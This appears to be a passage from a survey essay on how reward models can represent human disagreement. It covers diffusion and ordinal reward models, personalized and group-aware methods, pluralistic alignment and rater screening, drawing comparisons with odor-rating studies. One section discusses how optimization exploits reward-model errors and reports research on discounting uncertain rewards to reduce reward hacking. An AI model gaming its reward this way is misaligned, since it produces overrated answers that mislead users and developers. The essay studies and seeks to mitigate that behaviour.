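The anchors probably didn't teach the model about disagreement. They came from other AI models' scores, and one score per answer can't show how much people disagree about it. The fitted variance may mostly reflect how hard those scores were to predict. The anchors also gave the model a second judgment of every answer's quality, which none of the baselines received. A fairer baseline would be a Bradley-Terry model that also learns from the extra scores. A better test of the idea itself would have several people rate each answer as bad, normal or good.

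### Diffusion and ordinal reward models

A bell curve has one peak, so it can't describe the scores of an answer that half the raters give a 1 and half give a 9. *Diffusion Reward Models*, by Wang, He and colleagues (2026), removes that limit with a model that turns random noise into a score step by step, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. A language model's representation of the request and answer guides the process. Each run produces one score, and 32 runs produce a distribution that can have several peaks.

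The main version of the diffusion model learned from 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. It averaged 66.2 over six benchmark scores, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM, which predicts one number per quality from the same data, and 64.1 for QRM, which predicts fixed percentiles. But much of the lead comes from one benchmark, RMB. Without it, QRM has the highest average at 64.7, followed by the diffusion model at 63.9 and ArmoRM at 61.9.

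Wang and colleagues compared the predicted distributions with repeated human ratings, as smell researchers can. In a dataset where several people rated each answer from 0 to 4, about 24% of answers got both low and high ratings for helpfulness. The model's distributions were closer to the human ratings than a single overall distribution used for every answer, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.80 against 1.03. For correctness, the model did better on that measure but slightly worse on two others. A single overall distribution is a weak baseline, though. A stronger one would predict each answer's mean rating and derive the spread from it, which worked fairly well for odor descriptors.

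The model produced several separate peaks for 63% of the answers with both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of the answers on which raters nearly agreed. Multiple peaks are therefore some evidence of disagreement, but a developer couldn't safely conclude from them that raters were split on a particular answer.

A second version learned from 273,000 comparisons, which have no scores. Wang and colleagues invented scores for them, giving the winner of every pair one point more than the loser. If similar answers sometimes win and sometimes lose, this model can learn two peaks, but the researchers, not the raters, determined the distance between them.

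*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a simpler approach. After reading an answer, a language model assigns a probability to each digit from 1 to 9 as its next word, and these probabilities form the distribution of scores. Training increases the probability that a score drawn for the chosen answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer. The reward is the average of the distribution. Trained on 130,000 comparisons, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points higher on each benchmark with this method than with the Bradley-Terry loss.

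That gain is real but small, and it may not come from representing disagreement. On a separate role-playing test, the ordinal model scored 68.1 after training on mixed data, compared with 66.3 for Bradley-Terry. A Bradley-Terry model that also used the size of the quality difference in each pair scored 67.9, almost closing the gap. Labels of good, normal or bad raised the ordinal model's score to 70.2. As with the anchors, much of the improvement seems to come from judging answers one at a time, which gives information that comparisons lack.

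### Personalized and group-aware reward models

The other response to disagreement is to learn who prefers what. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced *variational preference learning* (VPL), in which one network converts some of a user's past choices into a short list of numbers, with a measure of uncertainty. The reward model takes both this list and an answer as input, so it can score the same answer differently for different users.

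Comparisons also make it hard to tell how much each user cares. Each choice depends only on the difference between two scores, so one user's scores may range from −1 to 1 and another's from −50 to 50 even if both care equally. VPL uses a classifier to keep users' scores within a similar range, which makes training more stable, but the common range is a convention. In the first example, perfect personal models would show that 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, but you couldn't tell from decisive choices between the two that the minority has ten times as much at stake. Perfect individual predictions are therefore enough to calculate the mean for smell ratings, but may not be for comparisons.

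*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) models groups instead of individuals. Its algorithm alternates between sorting raters into groups with similar choices and fitting a reward model to each group. The AI system is then trained to maximize the lowest group score. In the example, A and B each leave one group with nothing, so this rule ranks them equally. It would rank a third answer that gave everyone 0.5 above both, even though B's mean benefit is eight times as large. Whether that's the right choice depends on whose preferences should count. The rule also has to compare scores between groups to find the worst-off one, and raters' choices between answers don't determine how those scores compare. *MPO* (2025) adds that the method requires several reward models and that its training tends to be unstable.

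**Do personalized models beat a pooled model?** *SynthesizeMe!* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested several personalized methods on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers, and about 720 participants in PRISM, an international study of people's chatbot preferences. The study kept requests on which tastes could plausibly differ and pairs of answers on which AI judges disagreed. Besides VPL, it tested GPO, which predicts a user's choices from a few examples, and PAL, which describes each user as a mixture of typical tastes. The paper's own method, SynthesizeMe, uses a language model to describe the user from past choices. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same methods on 2,830 requests about three subjects. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method ordered correctly, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama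 model in both studies.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 68.3 | 64.3 | 59.3 | 57.5 | 60.9 |
| GPO | 56.7 | 56.5 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 67.6 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| PAL | 56.7 | 54.2 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Trained with SynthesizeMe descriptions | 67.3 | 63.1 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 62.4 |

In the first two columns, the pooled model easily beats VPL, GPO and PAL, and adding descriptions of the user doesn't improve it. But the comparison favored the pooled model because it doesn't need a user's history, so Ryan and colleagues could train it on the full datasets, with tens of thousands of comparisons. The benchmark has only 1,338 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with a median of seven per user.

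When Ma and colleagues trained their models on that small filtered dataset, the pooled model lost its lead on two of the three subjects, which suggests that its earlier advantage came largely from having more data. The result isn't good evidence that GPO and VPL had learned people's tastes, though, because Ma and colleagues had only one request per user and left the users' histories out of their main test. Adding the raw histories to a reward model's input lowered its accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when another model first turned each history into a list of what the user probably wanted from the answer.

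The answers were also artificial. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer to meet the user's criteria and another to avoid them. The same model then had the highest accuracy in the test, 72% to 76%, without seeing any user's history, so some of what looks like personal taste in this benchmark must be predictable from the request alone.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports a more practical test, in which a reward model chose among 64 candidate texts for each user. SynthesizeMe captured only 1–2% of the possible improvement over a random choice, and a judge given no description of the user did no worse.

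So far, a pooled model with plenty of data is hard to beat. The same was true of smell, where the winning DREAM model put 80% of the weight on the panel mean. Personal data may become more useful as users supply more of it. In Ryan and colleagues' study, the accuracy of a language model with SynthesizeMe's prompts rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each choice added between two and 15. A fair test would train pooled and personalized models on the same comparisons, then score them on new choices by people who had already made many.

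### What smell data have that preference data lack

The Keller and Vosshall ratings are absolute. A pleasantness rating of 70 has meaning without a second smell for comparison, so a modeler can calculate the panel's mean and spread. Averaging preferences from comparisons instead gives something like a Borda count, so developers who want the mean should have people rate at least some answers one at a time. Ratings don't make benefits fully comparable either, because people use scales differently and two people who both give a 9 may not benefit equally. But ratings can show that an answer is divisive, which a win rate can't. A developer who only wants to predict what share of people will choose A over B can use comparisons alone, with several raters per pair.

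The smell raters also judged some molecules twice, so a modeler can estimate how much of their disagreement is stable. Preference datasets rarely include such repeats, so the modeler has to decide how much weight to give each user's own data by testing different weights on new choices. If the results are poor, the modeler can't tell whether users have no stable tastes or the model failed to find them.

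Finally, the smell raters were identifiable people who all judged the same molecules. This makes it possible for a model to learn individual ratings, since any two raters can be compared on hundreds of shared items. Some preference datasets also identify their raters, but chatbot users mostly write their own requests. If one user picks short answers and another picks long ones, they may have different tastes, or one may be asking for facts and the other for stories. A developer could tell these explanations apart by giving every new user the same dozen comparisons, chosen to cover the main ways people differ.

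### Scores that a system tries to maximize

An odor predictor usually just describes molecules. If its errors are as often too high as too low, they roughly cancel over many molecules. A reward model's errors don't cancel, because the AI system looks for answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because it is overrated. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) explains that optimization amplifies a preference model's errors.

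The simplest form of optimization is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of 16 answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors are independent of quality and also have a standard deviation of 1. The winning answer will score about 2.5 points above average, but only 1.25 of those points will reflect true quality, and the rest will be error. Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the system over thousands of steps to produce higher-scoring answers, including kinds of answers that no rater has judged.

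A perfume company that searches 500,000 molecules for the highest predicted pleasantness has the same problem, but molecules don't adapt to the predictor. Someone will also smell the top-scoring ones before the company sells them, whereas a chatbot's answers usually go straight to the user.

This favors reward models that estimate where they might be wrong. A common precaution is to score an answer by $\mu-\lambda\sigma$, its predicted mean minus a multiple of its predicted spread. But the spread can come from gaps in the model's training data or from disagreement among people. A penalty makes sense for uncertainty due to missing data, which an optimizer can exploit and more data can reduce. Disagreement remains however much data the developer collects, and penalizing it lowers the scores of answers that a minority values highly.

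In the first example, B has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4.9, while A has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. With $\lambda=0.4$, B still scores higher, at 2.0 to A's 0.4. With $\lambda=1$, A scores 0.1 and B scores −0.9, so a cautious developer who had learned the whole distribution would choose the same answer as the Bradley-Terry model.

Formenti and colleagues estimate ignorance separately by training several preference models and measuring how much their predictions differ. They then train language models to find comparisons on which those predictions differ, so that people can label those comparisons next. Several models can make the same mistake, so their predictions can agree and still be wrong.

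The evidence that penalties help is mixed. Wang and colleagues used $\lambda=0.4$ to choose among 32 answers, which raised accuracy from 57.6% to 57.8%. Fang and colleagues also found that lower percentiles picked better answers, and they saw a larger effect in reinforcement learning. Answer quality soon fell with the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels and the mean-and-variance model without anchors, while the versions with anchors stayed stable. But the reward model used to judge those answers gives each one a single score for everyone, so it couldn't show whether the penalty had hurt a minority.

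Singha (2026) reports a much larger benefit in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. The method discounts rewards when value estimates differ or raters disagree, and it cut the exploitation of faulty rewards by up to 93.6%. The tests used simple grid worlds, simulated robots and simulated raters. Singha assumed that disagreement between raters was a sign of an unreliable reward, which is often untrue when people have different tastes.

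Optimizing against a reward model is especially risky when the model is personalized. A model fitted to seven of a user's choices will have larger errors about that user than a pooled model has about the average person. Pulling personal scores toward the average, by the amount that best predicts new choices, protects well against these errors as long as the system's answers resemble those in the data. Reinforcement learning moves the system away from such answers, so a weight on personal data that works well for prediction is probably too high for training.

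## Whose judgments an AI system should follow

Even if a reward model could perfectly predict how every user would rate every answer, a developer would still have to decide what the AI system should do when users disagree. Suppose five people would rate answer A at 9, 9, 9, 1 and 1, and all would rate answer B at 5. Most of them prefer A, but a developer who cares most about not letting anyone down would choose B, and no further ratings could prove that choice wrong.

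Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of rules that makes this choice explicit. If person $i$ gives an answer the rating $u_i$, the answer's overall value is

$$w_\alpha=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

where a higher $\alpha$ means a heavier penalty for inequality.

| $\alpha$ | Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
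|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mean rating | 5.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | Between the mean and the geometric mean | 4.8 | 5 |
| 1 (as a limit) | Geometric mean | 3.7 | 5 |
| ∞ (as a limit) | Lowest rating | 1 | 5 |

The better answer changes from A to B when $\alpha$ is about 0.4. Choosing $\alpha$ is a question of fairness, so a developer can't settle it by collecting more ratings.

### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a developer can avoid giving everyone the same one-sided answer. A system with *Overton pluralism* presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The Overton window is the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A system with *steerable pluralism* answers faithfully from a chosen perspective. A system with *distributional pluralism* gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

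For example, *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples), while 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion.

| Form | What a model has to learn | What it would do with the Malaysian question |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Which answers have substantial support, but not their exact shares | Explain the case for each position in one answer |
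| Steerable | The judgments of a given person or group | Argue for equal treatment if the user asks for that view |
| Distributional | The full distribution | Support the privileges in 49 of 100 conversations and equal treatment in 48 |

A system trained on majority answers would support the privileges every time because of a one-point lead. A system trained on the distribution of answers would be useful to a researcher simulating a survey, but it would give a user who asked for advice only one side of the argument, chosen more or less at random.

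All three forms also require choosing a population. In the same survey, 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges and 65% of East Malaysians supported equal treatment. A model can predict a country's overall responses correctly and still be wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose the same option. A model that swaps the two percentages predicts the overall 50% exactly, but misses each group's share by 60 percentage points.

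### How well models do

The most detailed scores are for Overton pluralism. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 people representative of the US population. Each person answered three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control and religion, then rated from 1 to 5 how well eight chatbots' answers represented their own view. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers treated people who voted alike as holding the same viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if the people who held that view rated the answer at least 4 on average.

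| Answers | Viewpoints covered | Viewpoints covered, weighted by number of holders |
|---|---|---|
| Average chatbot | 39% | 48% |
| Best chatbot (DeepSeek V3) | 42% | 53% |
| An answer covering only one viewpoint (in the last column, the largest) | 17% | 52% |
| Any of the eight chatbots | 69% | 77% |

The weighted scores are surprisingly low. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored higher than seven of the eight chatbots, so failing to satisfy small minorities doesn't fully explain the low scores. Some of the shortfall may be noise, because only about 60 people answered each question. They were split into seven to ten groups on average, so a few low ratings could decide whether a viewpoint counted as covered. The chatbots also date from early 2025, and newer ones may score higher.

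Repeating such a study for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on 15 of the questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the scores people gave the chatbots and the scores based on the AI judge's predictions. But they replaced the human ratings of only one chatbot at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each comparison still came from people. Ranking all eight by the judge's own scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking and moves Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first, so I would not use this judge to choose between models.

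A bland answer can seem unbiased yet represent nobody, so a neutral answer isn't always a pluralistic one. In a comparison of seven chatbots, those that covered more viewpoints tended to strike people as more politically slanted, but with so few chatbots the pattern could easily be chance. Developers can train a model directly to cover more viewpoints. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a single small model, whereas an earlier system had to merge the outputs of several community-specific models.

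Training a model to be a helpful assistant seems to reduce its distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with survey answers from several countries, before and after such training, and nearly all the models were further from the human distribution afterwards. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. Those models are now old, but *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which the preferences of 21 leading models varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries.

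The loss may be smaller than it looks. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* finds that, on open-ended questions, trained models mostly drop irrelevant and unhelpful material and combine into one longer answer what the original model would have spread over several. A system that lists every view in every answer does well on Overton pluralism, but this leaves no variety between its answers, so it can score badly on distributional pluralism.

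Developers can recover some variety through prompting. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares book reviews by people and by language models. When the models wrote as a range of personas, they covered more of the topics that people raised, and in more realistic proportions, than when variety came from random sampling. They were much worse at covering whole perspectives, which combine opinions on several topics. Measures of coverage like these depend on how researchers sort text into categories. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) avoids fixed categories by comparing models' writing with individual people's, which can reveal events or relationships that the models leave out.

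Steerable pluralism has no comparable headline score. *POW* (2025) instructed models to adopt extreme political positions and used their failures to stay in character to map which views they would express. Developers may have intended such refusals. A model can also appear to follow a perspective without having adopted it, which is harder to notice. In one of the domains that *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested, models that differed greatly in how closely they followed an organization's decision process reached similarly accurate decisions. A model that reaches accurate decisions without following the process closely could go wrong on an unusual case, where its shortcuts and the organization's values lead to different decisions.

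### How raters change a model

The PRISM dataset contains chatbot preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and researchers have used it to test personalized reward models. Chua and colleagues cite it as evidence that these preferences are subjective and depend on context. It is less useful for estimating preferences in any one country. It averages 20 people per country, and in a sample that size, an estimated share of 30% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

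Ali and colleagues tested how much the choice of raters matters. They collected 27,375 ratings of AI answers on gender-related topics from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained seven language models on feedback from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings gave less toxic answers than models trained on men's. Answers showed more emotional awareness when the ratings came from liberals rather than conservatives, and from White rather than Black participants. The differences were small, at three to five percentage points, but consistent across the seven models.

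Black participants rated the original answers higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, so their ratings called for less change in the models. This does not mean that they cared less about empathy. They may have perceived more empathy in the answers or used the scale more generously, and five answers per person are too few to tell which.

The researchers also varied what they did when raters disagreed about toxicity. The table shows the change compared with a model that had no such training.

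| Training labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal. But averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, so the result better supports choosing averages over majority votes than choosing distributions over averages. Training only on answers with full agreement may have done poorly because there were too few of them. Raters agreed completely on only about 15% of the answers, which would leave roughly 260 of 1,761 for training unless the researchers made the datasets equal in size. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the toxicity of the outputs by a single standard. The experiment therefore shows that varied ratings can help a model meet one standard, but not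 whether the model serves different people better.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua and colleagues let raters accept more than one answer. Twenty Malaysians judged AI answers to 107 locally sensitive questions. Each question had three answers, all judged by the same three people. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the raters. A system that learns only to give the most widely accepted answer would discard the other acceptable ones.

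The 79% figure doesn't show that the answers reflect different valid perspectives, because lenient raters would produce it too. The raters accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support.

The raters' written reasons are better evidence. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted an answer with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations, and valued its balance. The study also adds to the case for judging answers one at a time, because people who have to choose one answer will do so even if they would have been happy with all three answers.

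### Screening out inconsistent raters

Researchers usually discard some raters before they train a model. According to the extended version of their paper (2025), Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving the same rating on all five scales. Chua and colleagues selected 44 people and had 20 left after checking quality and matching records. The odor map's panel included only people with a retest correlation above 0.35.

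If researchers drop raters who disagree with the rest of the panel, they remove minority judgments. It is safer to drop raters whose own ratings of the same smell are inconsistent, because someone with unusual but consistent ratings will pass.

Even that test favors some honest raters over others. Suppose two people's ratings have the same occasion noise, with a variance of 400. One has strong feelings, so their stable judgments also have a variance of 400, while the other has mild feelings and a stable variance of 100. Their retest correlations are

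$$\frac{400}{400+400}=0.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{100}{100+400}=0.2$$

A cutoff of 0.35 keeps the first person and drops the second, even though the second person's ratings are no noisier. A panel screened this way will have too many people with strong opinions. The screening may also exclude people who can't smell some of the odors or who are rating in a second language.

Rejecting people who give identical ratings is more likely to exclude people for their opinions than an attention check that tells them which button to press, because a person who answers "neutral" throughout may be careless or may have no strong view. A researcher can measure any resulting bias by asking some of the rejected people to rate again and comparing their ratings with those of the people who passed.

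### Answering as a member of a group

Developers who lack data on individuals can tell a language model to answer as a member of a group, such as young Malay women. How well this works depends partly on how well group membership predicts people's judgments, and it often predicts them poorly. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.38 among men and the same among women. Rankings of smells and ratings of artworks also varied widely among people from the same culture or region.

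*Whose view of safety?* takes the opposite position, calling demographics a "crucial proxy" for people's views on whether AI-generated images are harmful. In the study, a large and demographically varied pool of raters judged images for 1,000 prompts, and their judgments differed significantly between groups. Both findings can be true, because with enough raters, researchers can reliably detect a difference between two groups' averages that is far too small to predict what one person thinks.

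Demographic labels are more useful for some questions than for others. If you guessed a young Malaysian's view on Bumiputera privileges from the national figures, you would be right about half the time, or 73% of the time if you knew that the person was Malay. That question concerns the legal position of the groups themselves, so it is probably close to the best case for demographic labels. Even there, a model that gave every Malay user the majority view would misrepresent more than a quarter of them.

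A language model adds its own errors, because it may know a group mainly through stereotypes. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompting models to represent particular countries led to harmful stereotypes. They also cite a study in which short descriptions of a person's values predicted that person's ratings better than demographics did.

Wu and Bodhwani propose a simple test of whether such prompts help. Let $P_H^g$ be the real distribution of answers in group $g$, $P_0$ the model's distribution without a prompt about the group, and $P_g$ its distribution with one. For some measure of distance $D$, the improvement is

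$$\Delta_g=D(P_0,P_H^g)-D(P_g,P_H^g)$$

For example, a model might support the privileges 50% of the time by default and 98% of the time when told to answer as a young Malay. The prompt clearly affects its answers, but the real figure for young Malays is 73%, so the error grows from 23 to 25 percentage points and $\Delta_g$ is negative. Wu and Bodhwani also advise testing models on questions where groups hardly differ, because a model that relies on stereotypes will produce false differences there.

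The persona prompts in the book-review study did bring models closer to the human distribution, so group prompts can be an easy way to get a wider range of answers, but they are a poor substitute for asking people in the group. Wu and Bodhwani think demographic labels are most defensible when used to define a population and check how well a model represents it. A developer could use the labels to find out whether a chatbot serves East Malaysians worse than other users, without assuming what any East Malaysian wants.

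### Votes, fixed standards and other alternatives to preferences

People who agree on this evidence can still disagree about what an AI system should do. Supporters of *social choice*, the theory of how groups make decisions, want developers to choose a rule for combining judgments openly, much as a country chooses an electoral system. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued for this in the 2024 paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Their argument is strong because training an ordinary reward model already combines judgments by something like a Borda count, whether or not anyone wanted that rule.

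As an alternative, Sorensen and colleagues suggest benchmarks that model each member of a representative jury and combine their judgments with a stated rule, such as one from the family above. They also point to Community Notes, the fact-checking system on Twitter (now X), which identifies notes that users who often disagree with each other find helpful.

No rule is neutral, though. Dong and colleagues draw on Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Someone also has to define the groups. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if every perspective gets equal weight, splitting one perspective into two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. An explicit rule still has these problems, but the people affected can see the choice and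 object to it.

On matters of safety and fact, many people would prefer a single standard to any kind of vote. If 30% of users wanted instructions for making a poison, providing them 30% of the time would be unfair to the victims, who have no say. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* separates goals that a system may trade off against one another from constraints it must always respect. Sorensen and colleagues also limit pluralism, reserving it for questions without an established correct answer, and warn that a poorly chosen range of views can create a false balance.

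The hard part is deciding which questions are settled. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. The second criterion could count a popular mistake as correct. Even a date can be contested. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which some people date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A good answer would give both dates and explain them. Safety standards also involve judgment, since men in Ali and colleagues' study rated the same answers as less toxic than women did.

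Other critics think that preferences are the wrong target. Sorensen and colleagues cite the philosopher John Tasioulas, who describes standard training on human feedback as "preference-based utilitarianism". People may choose a flattering answer over a useful one, or keep reading something they don't endorse. Some philosophers also hold that certain values can't be measured on a common scale. If they are right, no single score can represent those values, even for one person.

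These critics think developers should start from principles or a fair process. Engelmann and Movva (2025), in *LLMs' Pluralistic Compatibility*, distinguish pluralism in how developers make a model from pluralism in the values it expresses. The first doesn't require the second, since a diverse group of citizens could agree on principles for a chatbot that then treats every user alike. The citizens would probably disagree about the principles too, so they would still need a way to decide. But they could discuss their reasons first, unlike raters who only click on one of two answers.

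### Where the comparison with smell fails

Reasons matter much less in judgments of smell than in moral judgments. Someone who finds an odor foul doesn't have to justify it, and an argument is unlikely to make it pleasant. People do give reasons for moral judgments, and sometimes change their minds when they hear better ones. If a rater changes their mind this way between two rounds of a study, the five-part sum counts the change as occasion noise. A developer who uses shrinkage to remove that noise may discard the most carefully considered judgment in the data.

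Moral judgments can also be mistaken. The odor panel was wrong about which molecule smelled buttery, but each panelist was still the best authority on what they smelled. If someone supports stricter gun laws because they expect less violence, their view depends partly on evidence. If that expectation is false, a personalized model will learn the mistake as though it were a preference, and averaging won't remove it if most raters share it.

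A person's taste in smells is mostly their own business, except in shared spaces such as hotel lobbies. But an AI system's answer about how to treat an employee, a patient or a religious minority affects people outside the conversation, so the user's approval is a poor measure of whether the answer was good. Tailoring a chatbot to one user's taste is easy to defend if the user wants short answers, but much harder if they want answers that show contempt for a neighbor.

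People who know that their ratings will shape a widely used AI system have a reason to exaggerate, unlike smell panelists, who gain nothing by lying. Suppose three people rate how cautious a chatbot should be about medical advice, and their honest answers are 40, 50 and 80. If the developer uses the mean, the setting is about 57, and the third person can raise it to about 63 by answering 100. If the developer uses the median, the setting is 50 either way. Nobody can gain by exaggerating under the median as long as everyone prefers a setting closer to their own ideal.
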